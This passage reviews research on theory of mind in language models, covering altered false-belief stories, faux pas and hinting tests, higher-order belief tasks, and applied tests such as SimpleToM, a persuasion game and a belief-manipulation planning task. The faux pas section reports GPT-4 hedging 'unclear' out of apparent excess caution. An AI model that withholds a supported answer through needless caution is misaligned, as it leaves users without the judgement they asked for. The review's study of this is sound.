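In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote one new story for each of Ullman's alterations, because newer models might have seen the originals in training. In a typical story, a shoebox labelled "nike shoes" is full of toys. They gave full marks for a right answer with sound reasoning, and half marks for a near miss or a wrong answer that the model later corrected. The table shows the totals of their published marks.

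| Model | Four stories about misleading or useless signs (8 questions) | Character hears of the move (2 questions) | See-through containers (2 questions) | Object on containers (2 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 88% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 69% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

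Reasoning models solved most of the kinds of story that GPT-3.5 had failed. Some of the deductions they received are questionable. GPT-5 got its only zero on these two groups for saying which way a driver who can't read will turn at a road sign, a question that has no definite answer. R1 lost half a mark on a true-or-false question because it mistook the statement it was supposed to judge for part of the story.

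Claude did better with reasoning than without. In one story, Jake puts toys into a shoebox and writes the label himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, noting that Jake had just put the toys there. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that models often have the knowledge they need and that reasoning makes them more likely to use it. The example supports them, although a follow-up question can also lead a model to treat its first answer as wrong.

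All the models failed the story with an object on top of the containers, and only GPT-5 got any marks for the one with see-through containers. De Haan and colleagues think these stories require the reader to picture the scene, which people do without noticing and language models can't easily do. Claude's reasoning suggests instead that it seems to have recognised the plot and ignored the change to it. When a flower moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, Claude listed the events correctly, called the story a classic false-belief task, and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

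However, the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The new stories leave out the sentence in which the character looks around the room. Adu has only just come in when the model has to say where he will look, so "on the chest" is a defensible answer. Each score rests on two questions about one story, and de Haan and colleagues did not test people. They also don't give scores for a new version of the story about Mark.

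### Too ready to see a mistaken character

Larger tests give better evidence that an old error persists. De Haan and colleagues reproduce Kim and colleagues' 2025 results for a reworded version of ToMi, which score false-belief and true-belief questions separately. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right and 36% of the true-belief questions. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had the opposite bias, getting 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief questions.

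Kim and colleagues varied how much o3-mini, another reasoning model from OpenAI, reasoned before it answered. Between the lowest and the highest setting, its score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs and fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true beliefs, so its average stayed at 64%. More reasoning made the model more likely to treat characters as mistaken. The full version of o1 did not follow this pattern, since its true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning and its false-belief score stayed above 95%.

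*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) found the same imbalance in 17 open-weight models, using Trott and colleagues' 192 passages. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The verb also strongly influenced scores. Models scored higher on false beliefs and lower on true beliefs when a passage ended with what a character "thinks", and the reverse when it ended with where the character goes.

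The researchers trace the verb's influence to how people use it. Someone who knows that Bo went to the store will normally say that Alex "knows" it too, so "thinks" suggests that the speaker is unsure or disagrees. In one family of models whose training they could follow, the effect appeared during the first stage, when a model only learns to predict text. Across the models, training to follow instructions weakened the effect and training to reason strengthened it.

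Adults also do slightly worse on the true-belief passages than on the false-belief ones, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe the gap as far larger in models. They don't conclude that models have no theory of mind, since a model might work out what the character saw and still answer wrongly because of the verb. But a reader who has just learned that John watched Mark move the book shouldn't need to rely much on the verb. The models' error is essentially the one Ullman found in GPT-3.5, and it has now been found across many more stories and models than he tested.

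### Whether models have learned the altered stories

Ullman foresaw that models might be trained on his stories, a problem he and his co-authors later called "training away". So he declined to publish a method for producing endless variations, and in a footnote he apologised to future researchers for publishing even these eight. Shapira and colleagues then released a larger set of the same type.

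De Haan and colleagues' new stories keep Ullman's plots, so a model trained on his paper could still recognise them. But the uneven results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Ullman published all eight alterations together, so a model that had simply learned his answers should also do well with see-through containers and with objects on top of them. Claude's gain from reasoning is further evidence, because switching reasoning off presumably doesn't remove anything the model has memorised. Neither argument is conclusive, because training on the published stories may have helped with some kinds of change more than others, and reasoning may help a model recall what it has seen.

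The alterations' influence on test design is easier to establish. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a study of how models represent beliefs internally, uses only stories designed to defeat the shortcuts that Ullman's work had exposed, including copying and reliance on the standard plot.

Another way to avoid the problem is to invent kinds of change that nobody has published. *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nickel, Schrewe and Flek, 2024) added five to those Ullman introduced. In one, something changes by itself while nobody is watching. Charlie buys a closed box of green mangoes, which turn red after a few days, and the model is asked what he believes is in the box. In some versions he knows that mangoes ripen, and in others he doesn't.

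Four open models got between 67% and 76% of single answers right on the unaltered stories and between 39% and 54% on the stories with an automatic change. Making containers transparent lowered the scores of three of the four models by less than four percentage points, perhaps because the models had already learned about transparent containers from published examples. But the mango story also takes more steps, because the reader has to work out what Charlie knows about fruit and then what he would conclude from it. Even on the unaltered stories, three of the four models never got all 16 answers about a story right, so there was little understanding for a change to disrupt. The stories about automatic changes would be a better test of the reasoning models that now solve most of Ullman's stories.

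## GPT-4 compared with people on wider sets of tests

Nearly all the stories Kosinski and Ullman used are about what someone thinks is in a container, or where someone will look for an object. People use theory of mind for much more than that. If a friend sitting by a closed window says it's a bit hot, you realise she would like you to open it. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists seven kinds of mental-state understanding: beliefs, knowledge, perceptions, desires, intentions, emotions and non-literal communication, which includes irony and white lies. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen point out that even people who score high on one theory-of-mind test don't necessarily score high on another.

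From 2023, several groups therefore gave models whole sets of tests and compared their scores with people's.

### Five tests in fifteen separate sessions

Strachan and colleagues' 757-person study of altered stories was a side experiment. Their main study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with people on five tests. One consists of false-belief stories with true-belief controls. In the irony test, the reader has to judge whether a character means what he says. Each story in the hinting task ends with a remark like the one about the heat, and the reader has to explain what the speaker means and what she wants done. In the Strange Stories, which the psychologist Francesca Happé published in 1994, the reader has to explain why a character says something that isn't literally true, for instance to spare someone's feelings. The last test is about faux pas, remarks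 that hurt someone because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten something.

Each model took each test 15 times, each time in a new chat so it couldn't draw on earlier answers. About 50 people took each test online. Four of the tests were publicly available and might have been in the training data, so the researchers added new stories with the same logic but different details. The table shows how each model compared with people on the published stories and the irony test.

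| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Equal (almost no errors) | Equal (almost no errors) | Equal (almost no errors) |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Better | About equal | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | About equal | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

GPT-4 outscored people by a small margin on irony and hinting and by a larger one on the Strange Stories. It did about as well on the new stories as on the published ones, so it probably wasn't repeating memorized answers. Strachan and colleagues consider this check weak for false beliefs and faux pas, because those stories follow a fixed pattern that a model could exploit as a shortcut.

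Fifteen sessions are much better than one, but they aren't equivalent to testing 15 people. They measure how consistently one model answers the same 7 to 16 stories, so they can't show whether it would keep its lead on other hints or other kinds of irony.

GPT-4 scored nearly 100% on the hinting task in Strachan and colleagues' study, but another group got a much lower result. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Brunet-Gouet and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored about 67%, compared with about 80% for typical adults. The two groups may have used different versions of GPT-4, or one may have graded more strictly, but a gap of about 30 points is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how well the model understands hints.

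### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The reader has to answer several questions about the story, but Strachan and colleagues scored only the one about whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no.

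GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but replied that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. Nearly all the errors by both GPT models were of this kind, and only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know. According to Holl-Etten and colleagues, GPT-4 scored about 60% on the test and people scored about 90%.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, because the story doesn't state the social rule against insulting a friend's new curtains. It might generate the right explanation along with others but be unable to choose between them. Or it might infer that Lisa probably didn't know, but be too cautious to say so without proof.

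To find out, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. A model that couldn't make the inference should still fail, and one that couldn't choose should call both answers equally plausible. GPT-4 answered every question correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had been too cautious, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to state things it couldn't support.

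Excess caution is the best of the three explanations, but the new wording also made the task easier by giving GPT-4 both possibilities and asking it to compare them. GPT-4's perfect score shows that it could do this when asked, but it may not have worked out the likelier answer earlier, when it called the matter unclear. Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT models, unlike people, don't spontaneously make such inferences to resolve uncertainty. The answer "unclear" isn't false, since the story never states what Lisa knew, but most people would find it oddly guarded, so it is debatable whether it counts as a mistake.

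#### A perfect score for the wrong reason

In every faux pas story, the right answer is that the speaker didn't know. A model that always gave this answer would get full marks on both wordings of the question. This could explain why LLaMA2 scored 100% in 14 of the 15 sessions and why GPT-4 got a perfect score on the reworded questions.

The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was awkward and wrote poetry at school, meets a former classmate, Amanda, at a reunion. Amanda either makes fun of an awkward boy who wrote poetry, asks where the bar is, or asks Michael whether he still writes poetry. The first remark suggests that she doesn't recognise him, the last suggests that she does, and the question about the bar gives no clue either way.

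The 900 people in this experiment judged the speaker more likely to know in the last version than in the neutral one, and less likely in the faux pas version. GPT-4's answers followed the same pattern. Its answers to the neutral version were unsure more often than people's (42 of 90, compared with 28 of 303). LLaMA2 did not distinguish the neutral version from the one in which Amanda evidently recognises Michael. It also answered in every case that someone had made an offensive remark, even when Amanda had only asked about the bar.

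Only the extra experiments showed that GPT-4, which scored low on the original test, could tell these cases apart, and that LLaMA2, which scored above people, largely couldn't. The other tests in the set had no such follow-up. Every story in the hinting task ends with a hint, for example, so a model that tends to interpret any remark as a request would have an advantage that isn't visible in its score.

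Holl-Etten and colleagues give some further support to the idea that GPT-4 was too cautious. In November 2023, they gave it the adult version of the faux pas test in English and German, ten times in each language. Their raters judged whether an answer was right separately from whether it contained a word like "maybe". GPT-4 came close to human accuracy, but it hedged in up to 42% of its responses on the three tests they used. The grading can't fully explain the better result, because Strachan and colleagues had also tried crediting hedged answers, which helped only slightly. The prompts probably mattered too. GPT had tended to offer several possible answers in pilot tests, so Holl-Etten and colleagues wrote instructions to prevent this. Their human scores came from earlier studies, in which people got no such instructions.

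### Eleven models and 73 children

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared 11 models with Dutch and international schoolchildren. The 37 children aged seven and eight took the Strange Stories and two kinds of Sally–Anne story. The harder kind is about a belief about a belief. Anne goes home from the park for her wallet, and the ice-cream man tells Sally that he is moving his van from the fountain to the swings. He then meets Anne and tells her as well, which Sally doesn't know. Where does Sally think Anne has gone to buy ice cream? The right answer is the fountain.

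The 36 children aged nine and ten answered questions about longer stories with more layers of belief, such as whether Helen thought Sam didn't believe that she knew where a shop was.

Most of the models did worse than the children, but GPT-4 did better overall. It came close to a perfect score on the Strange Stories, even when the researchers replaced them with new ones. In the tests of beliefs about beliefs, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beat the children on the original ice-cream story but scored well below them on new stories that kept only the underlying puzzle. Altered false-belief stories had exposed the same weakness, which would not have shown up on the Strange Stories alone. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that books and online forums contain plenty of irony, jokes and misunderstandings, but offer less practice in working out who saw or heard what.

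The children's scores are a low standard for comparison. Seven- and eight-year-olds averaged 0.45 out of 1 on the simple Sally–Anne story, which most children pass years earlier. They had to read the story on a screen, type the answer and explain it, and the explanation was worth two of the three points. A child who named the right place but gave no reason got 0.33, so the average could have been 0.45 even if every child knew where Sally would look. A language model can easily write out a reason, so part of GPT-4's lead reflects writing skill.

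The test format also affected comparisons between models. None of the four models trained only to predict text reached the children's level, even though the researchers gave them unfinished sentences to complete and sometimes supplied the right answer before asking for the reason. Trott and colleagues later found that training to follow instructions made no significant difference across 41 models, but they compared the probabilities the models gave to two words. A model without that training may pick the right place and still explain the choice badly.

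By 2026, this test was too easy for the best models. De Haan and colleagues, who include two of the researchers from 2023, report that reasoning models scored perfectly on the Sally–Anne stories and almost perfectly on the Strange Stories.

### Beliefs about beliefs, up to the sixth order

The Sally–Anne ice-cream story involves only two characters' beliefs, but people can follow more. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested five models on chains of up to six mental states. They count the reader's own thinking as one of the states, so a question about what Sally believes is already second-order. They wrote seven new stories, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. The models judged each statement under four conditions. The researchers added up the probabilities a model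 gave to different spellings of "true" and "false" and took the larger total as its answer.

The human results come from 29,259 responses by people in Britain, each to a single statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about mental states for people and the two best models, GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM is a Google model from 2022, and the GPT-4 results date from January 2024.

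| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Street and colleagues report that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at the sixth order, with 52 right answers against 46 out of 56, but this difference isn't statistically significant. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and people was at the fifth order, where people did better.

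The column for people shows how often the majority was right, not how often a single person was. The researchers used the majority answer under each condition so that people, like the models, had one answer per statement. Each majority came from a group of about 52 people on average. If each person had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. So GPT-4 roughly equalled a vote among dozens of adults, and a typical adult answering alone may well have scored lower than it did.

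At the sixth order, most people disagreed with the official answer in ten of the 56 cases. Those statements may be very hard, or the official answers may be debatable, as some were in the common-sense tests. People also did much better at the fifth order than at the fourth, which is strange if each extra layer makes the task harder. With only 14 different statements at each order, a few odd ones could produce both the dip in people's scores and GPT-4's apparent lead.

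### EPITOME and the choice of model

EPITOME, a set of six experiments that psychologists had designed for people, gave a less favourable result. Jones and colleagues published it in 2024, but the main model they tested was the January 2022 version of GPT-3. Some of the results come from earlier studies, including the false-belief result that Trott and colleagues reported in 2022.

| Experiment | GPT-3 | People |
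|---|---|---|
| False belief | 74% | 83% |
| Nested mental states, up to seven levels | 73% | 84% |
| Explaining the feelings of characters in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Strange Stories | 83% | 86% |
| Recognising indirect requests | 50% | 63% |
| What "some" implies (two versions) | 25% / 45% | 59% / 73% |

GPT-3 was significantly worse than people on false beliefs, nested mental states and the meaning of "some". On nested mental states, it did no better than chance beyond the fifth level, while people were still above chance at the seventh. It scored higher than 73% of the participants on the Hemingway story, but some of them had trouble understanding the text. Those who answered all the comprehension questions correctly, as GPT-3 did, averaged 57%.

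The experiment on indirect requests is another case where an average misleads. Someone remarks that it's cold in a room with a broken heater. If she knows the heater is broken, she is probably just complaining, but if she doesn't, she may want someone to turn it on. GPT-3 treated every remark as a request and scored 50%. People found the task hard too, so GPT-3's score wasn't significantly below theirs. By the usual standard it had matched people, even though it ignored what the speaker knew, which the right answer depended on.

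EPITOME's results differ from those of Strachan and colleagues mainly because EPITOME didn't test GPT-4. Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn theory of mind from language alone, so they left out models that developers had trained on human ratings. Their result therefore provides little evidence about GPT-4, although people often contrast the two studies directly. On the Strange Stories, which both studies used, the older model that EPITOME tested already scored close to people.

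But the tests differ as well. In two of the EPITOME experiments, the right interpretation of a remark depends on what the speaker knows, so a model can't score well by always interpreting remarks the same way. GPT-3 did worst on those two, and larger versions of it were generally no better at them. Strachan and colleagues' hinting task has no condition in which the speaker's knowledge changes the right interpretation, so GPT-4's high score there doesn't show that it would have passed such a test.

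On other sets of tests, GPT-4 itself scored below people. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that it scored 10.1 percentage points below the human average on ToMBench, which covers eight types of task in English and Chinese. In tests of theory of mind, GPT-4 matched or beat people on many short stories but did worse than they did on others that people found no harder.

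### Comparisons with newer models

Some recent studies report that models do better than people. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged 56%. But the human average comes from the studies in which psychologists first tried out the tests. Those people answered at a different time and perhaps under different conditions, so the 25-point gap is only a rough estimate.

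Tests of emotion don't all favour the models, either. Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, asked GPT-4 to name the main character's feeling in 58 short Italian stories. It got 38 right, while 54 typical adults averaged 40. The researchers ran the test on GPT-4 once, in a single chat, and graded its second answer to each story, after asking it to be more precise. They didn't give people this extra prompt, so the close scores overstate how well GPT-4 did by comparison.

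A model can also differ from people by being more accurate. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave OpenAI models a version of a false-belief task that adults tend to get slightly wrong. Readers who know where an object is overestimate how likely an ignorant character is to look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 did not show this bias. The human results date from 2007, so this isn't a matched comparison, but the bias is well known. GPT-5 did better than adults at working out what the character believes, but it didn't judge as people do.

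#### Two sides of a favour

Chen and colleagues made a much closer comparison by giving 48 Chinese university students and 12 models from 2025 and 2026 the same 24 situations, questions and five-point scale. In one situation, it starts to pour after class and a student shares an umbrella with a classmate who has none. Half of the participants read the stories as the person helping and half as the person receiving help. They rated how grateful the recipient was, among other things. The models read both versions, 30 times each.

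The researchers also varied how much the recipient needed the help. People rated gratitude 1.3 points higher when the need was pressing than when there was no need, and the models' differences ranged from 1.2 to 1.8 points. The models' ratings therefore reflected the situation at least as well as people's did. Imagining giving or receiving the help made much less difference to the models' ratings. People who imagined receiving it rated the gratitude 0.76 points higher than those who imagined giving it. The models' differences ranged from 0.05 to 0.73, and 11 of the 12 were clearly below the human figure. Telling the models to answer as a Chinese university student closed only about a quarter of the average gap between them and people.

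The identical wording makes this comparison fairer than most, but the human difference comes from two groups of 24 students in one city and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.1 points. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results don't show their best performance.

It is also unclear whether the models got anything wrong. Helpers who underestimate how grateful the other person is are arguably making a mistake, and a model that rates both sides alike avoids it. Understanding people well would include knowing that they make this mistake, but Chen and colleagues didn't test for that. They asked the models how grateful the recipient was, not how a typical helper and a typical recipient would answer. The models might be able to predict that helpers tend to play down what they have done, even though their answers didn't show it.

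## Whether models act on the beliefs they can state

Suppose Anne is searching the office for a backpack that Tom has just seen in the kitchen. He will probably tell her where it is without anyone first asking him what she believes. Most of the tests described so far ask the model about a belief or a feeling, so it doesn't have to recognise for itself that this is what it needs to work out. A model might answer such questions well and still ignore what people believe when it has to predict their behaviour or decide what to do itself. Using beliefs in these ways is called applied theory of mind.

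### Choosing whom to help

Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, tested this by changing the question in about 500 ToMi stories. In one story, Owen leaves before Nathan moves a suit from a cupboard to a basket. The original question is where Owen will look for the suit. Zhou and colleagues added that both men plan to use the suit soon, and asked the models which character they would most want to help by giving information. The answer is Owen, since only he is wrong about where the suit is.

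GPT-4 got 93% of the original questions right but only 50% of the new ones, where guessing would give 26%. People found the new questions easy. When 20 people judged about 80 of the stories, at least 17 of them agreed on the answer for each story.

To find out why the models failed, the researchers gave them hints. Stating that Owen would look in the cupboard greatly raised scores. So did a hint saying only that the useful information was about an item's location, which doesn't reveal what Owen believes. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models' main difficulty was picking out the relevant inference from the many that a story allows. GPT-4 reached 71% when they told it to predict what might happen next and then consider which action would help. Strachan and colleagues similarly suspected that GPT models don't make such inferences unprompted.

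In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) describe this as a general weakness of research on theory of mind in models. Before inferring what Owen believes, one has to realise that his beliefs matter and decide how many layers of belief to follow. A question about where Owen will look already gives the model most of this information.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, asked models three questions about each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether she is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. The test is designed to detect models that answer that Mary doesn't know about the mould but then predict that she will report it.

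The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might signal that beliefs matter. Language models wrote 3,600 of them, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid in every respect. These are the results for four of the 21 models:

| Model | Does the character know? | What will the character do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |
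| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o mini's 40.6% means that it usually expected characters to act on information they didn't have. In at least 52% of the stories, it must have made this mistake despite correctly saying that the character was unaware, because it got 93.0% of the awareness questions right and 59.4% of the behavior questions wrong.

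Larger models had the same weakness. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 (which the researchers added later) all scored above 95% on questions about what the character knew, and at least 30 points lower on questions about what the character would do. The reasoning model o1-preview had the best score on behaviour, 84.1%.

A story that opens with mould leads the reader to expect that someone will find it, which may partly explain the models' errors. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent than the models across the three questions.

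A more serious problem is that SimpleToM has no true-belief controls. The character is unaware of the key fact in every story, so the correct answers are always that they don't know it and that their action is reasonable. A model biased towards answering "no" would do well on the knowledge question and badly on the reasonableness question without considering anyone's beliefs. The scores above 95% may therefore overstate how well models infer what people know. This bias less easily explains the low scores on behaviour, because that question asks the model to choose between two actions rather than answer yes or no.

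### A missing ability or an unused one

SimpleToM has the kind of paired questions that BrainBench lacks. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues used it and three other tests to investigate why the gap exists. Models may be unable to work out what behaviour follows from a belief, or they may be able to but usually don't, in which case a little help should bring out the right answer.

The researchers tested three small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20B. They helped the models with a reminder about the character's mental state, with solved examples in the prompt, or with a few steps of extra training on the same examples, which they undid before moving on. Llama recognised what characters knew in 99.4% of the SimpleToM stories. The table shows how often it predicted their behaviour correctly.

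| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Behaviour predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Extra training | 37.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% |
| Solved examples | 66.0% |
| Reminder and extra training | 69.7% |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that a good part of the gap can be closed, so the usual scores understate what models can do. They don't claim that the model already had all the necessary knowledge. A reminder about what Mary knows accounts for some of the improvement, much as Pi and colleagues' added sentences helped with the transparent container. The solved examples also made Llama worse at judging whether an action was reasonable, lowering its score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so they didn't teach it a general ability to reason from beliefs.

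The gap also varies between tests. It was small on OpenToM, a set of longer stories with several characters. On DynToM, which follows how mental states change from scene to scene, Qwen did better on the applied questions than the plain ones. DynToM gives the best evidence of a missing ability. Even with a table of the characters' mental states in the prompt, Qwen answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly and Llama 22.0%. The researchers leave open whether better help would have raised these scores. They also did not test large models, so their diagnosis may not hold for the leading ones.

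### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests are "broken" for language models. Tests designed for people rely on the assumption that someone who can predict what another person will do will also use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues think nobody should assume this of a model. They call the ability to predict behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to it functional theory of mind.

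Their main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who makes the same move 100 times in a row. Anyone who notices that the opponent always plays rock should switch to paper. The researchers measured regret, or how many points a player falls short of the best possible play. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Always playing paper against rock earns 1 point per round, while random play earns 0 on average, so its average regret is 1 per round.

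Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97, about the same as random play. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. The best model, Mixtral, had a regret of 0.54.

This is a clear example of a prediction that has no effect on behaviour, but the prediction hardly involves theory of mind, because after 20 rocks in a row a program only has to continue the pattern. The researchers also tested a simple program that learns from a table of past moves and rewards. Its regret was 0.08, far lower than any language model's, and nobody would say that it understands people. Passing such a test is therefore little evidence that a model understands people unless the opponent has beliefs or wishes that the player needs to work out, though failing it is still a bad sign.

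### Finding out what someone wants

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a persuasion game, MindGames, in which one player must act on what another knows and wants. The persuader tries to get the target to choose one of three proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, while the target lacks four pieces of information. In one round, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target dislikes fast development, likes increased public trust, and at first prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if the persuader also reveals that B slows development and increases public trust, the target will choose B.

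The persuader can't lie and always loses by revealing everything. The persuader is shown what the target knows and wants in the easier condition but has to ask in the harder one. The target is a scripted program that treats whatever it is told as true, answers questions about itself truthfully and picks the proposal that best fits its preferences.

In the harder condition, 124 people won 29% of their games. OpenAI's o1-preview won about 18%, not significantly above the 10% that the researchers allowed for luck. When the target's knowledge and wishes were shown on the screen, o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%.

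o1-preview's messages show why it did badly when it had to ask what the target knew and wanted. Its first message revealed 2.3 pieces of information on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about all of this in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%.

Moore and colleagues conclude that planning with a theory of mind "appears cleanly present in humans and absent in LLMs", but their own follow-up makes this hard to accept. When they made o1-preview choose on each turn between revealing something and asking something, it won 16 of 20 games in the harder condition. It could evidently use the answers once it had asked, but it had not realised on its own that it needed to ask, a weakness similar to the one Zhou and colleagues had found in GPT-4. Still, people needed no such prompting, and realising that you don't know what someone wants is an important part of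 dealing with them.

The human results are also odd. People did no better when they could read the target's wishes on the screen, and some never won. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't fully understand the instructions. Participants lost 71% of their games, so their results are a poor standard for human ability. The model tested, o1-preview, dates from September 2024 and is no longer a good guide to what models can do.

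### Arranging what people see

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment in which the player changes others' beliefs without talking to anyone. The player gets a list of goals. For example, Olivia must be in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, but Olivia must believe the laptop is in the break room. The player can move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change properties such as the laptop's charge.

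To reach this goal, the player brings Olivia and the laptop to the break room so that she sees it there. The player then sends her to the cafeteria before moving the laptop to reception. If the player moves the laptop while Olivia is watching, she learns where it has gone and the plan fails.

Slater and colleagues started with 24 basic goals. Some require a true belief and others a false one, and some are about what one character thinks another believes. They combined two or three of these at a time to make 96 harder goals. All parts of a combined goal have to hold at the end, and a move that achieves one part can undo another. They set each of the 120 goals in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks.

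Six models attempted all 600 tasks, and 40 people did 15 each. In another version, the models read a story that achieves the goal and answered questions about it. They passed an item only if they got every question right. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involve a false belief.

| Player | Answered all the questions | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
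| People | not tested | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two larger Claude models had the familiar gap between stating beliefs and acting on them, and it was wide. GPT-5 had no such gap and was the only model to beat the human group. Its result is the best answer so far to the objection that models can state beliefs but can't use them.

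It isn't a complete answer, because GPT-5 still had a gap of at least 30 points on SimpleToM. The likely reason is that the goals in Slater and colleagues' test name the beliefs to be produced, so the model doesn't have to notice that beliefs matter. In the story about Mary, the question about what she will do doesn't mention what she knows. GPT-5's answers in the new test were also only loosely related to its actions. It achieved the goal in 74 of the 102 tasks where it had got a question wrong, so its answers and actions may not draw on the same understanding.

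True beliefs were much easier to produce. The published statistics imply that people succeeded in about 89% of these 160 tasks and GPT-5 in 87.5%. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in about 88%, although it succeeded in only one of the 440 false-belief tasks. To give someone a true belief, a player mostly has to let them see things, which often doesn't require keeping track of who has missed what.

GPT-5's success rate varied more between settings than people's did. It typically differed from its average by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for people. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may rely more than people do on associations between words, since the settings, such as a wedding and a hospital, differ only in names and objects. That may be true of models in general, whose odds of success were about 27% lower at the wedding than in the government building. The evidence for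 GPT-5 alone is weak, because with 120 tasks per setting, chance could produce differences of three or four points.

The human score depends heavily on how the researchers ran the test. They excluded anyone who couldn't complete two practice tasks in five attempts each, which probably raised the average. But the participants were paid about £9 an hour for an unfamiliar puzzle and had one try at each task. In a pilot with a text version like the one the models used, people did so badly that the researchers built a click-and-drag display for them. GPT-5 beat screened online participants, but this doesn't show that it plans around beliefs better than a motivated adult.

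### Two repeated games

Olivia goes wherever the player sends her and has no plans of her own. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used opponents that adapt. In their inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee wants to avoid being caught shirking and to avoid working when nobody inspects.

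An employee who only repeats choices that have brought good results isn't thinking about the employer. One who estimates from past rounds how often the employer inspects has a first-order belief. A second-order belief is about what the employer expects the employee to do. For example, an employee who has been shirking a lot might reason that the employer will probably expect more shirking and inspect, so this is a good time to work.

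The participants played the employee in all 150 rounds, against a program that used second-order beliefs. GPT-5's earnings did not differ significantly from those of 67 people. GPT-4.1 earned much less because it shirked in about 95% of rounds, but it earned as much as people did when the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

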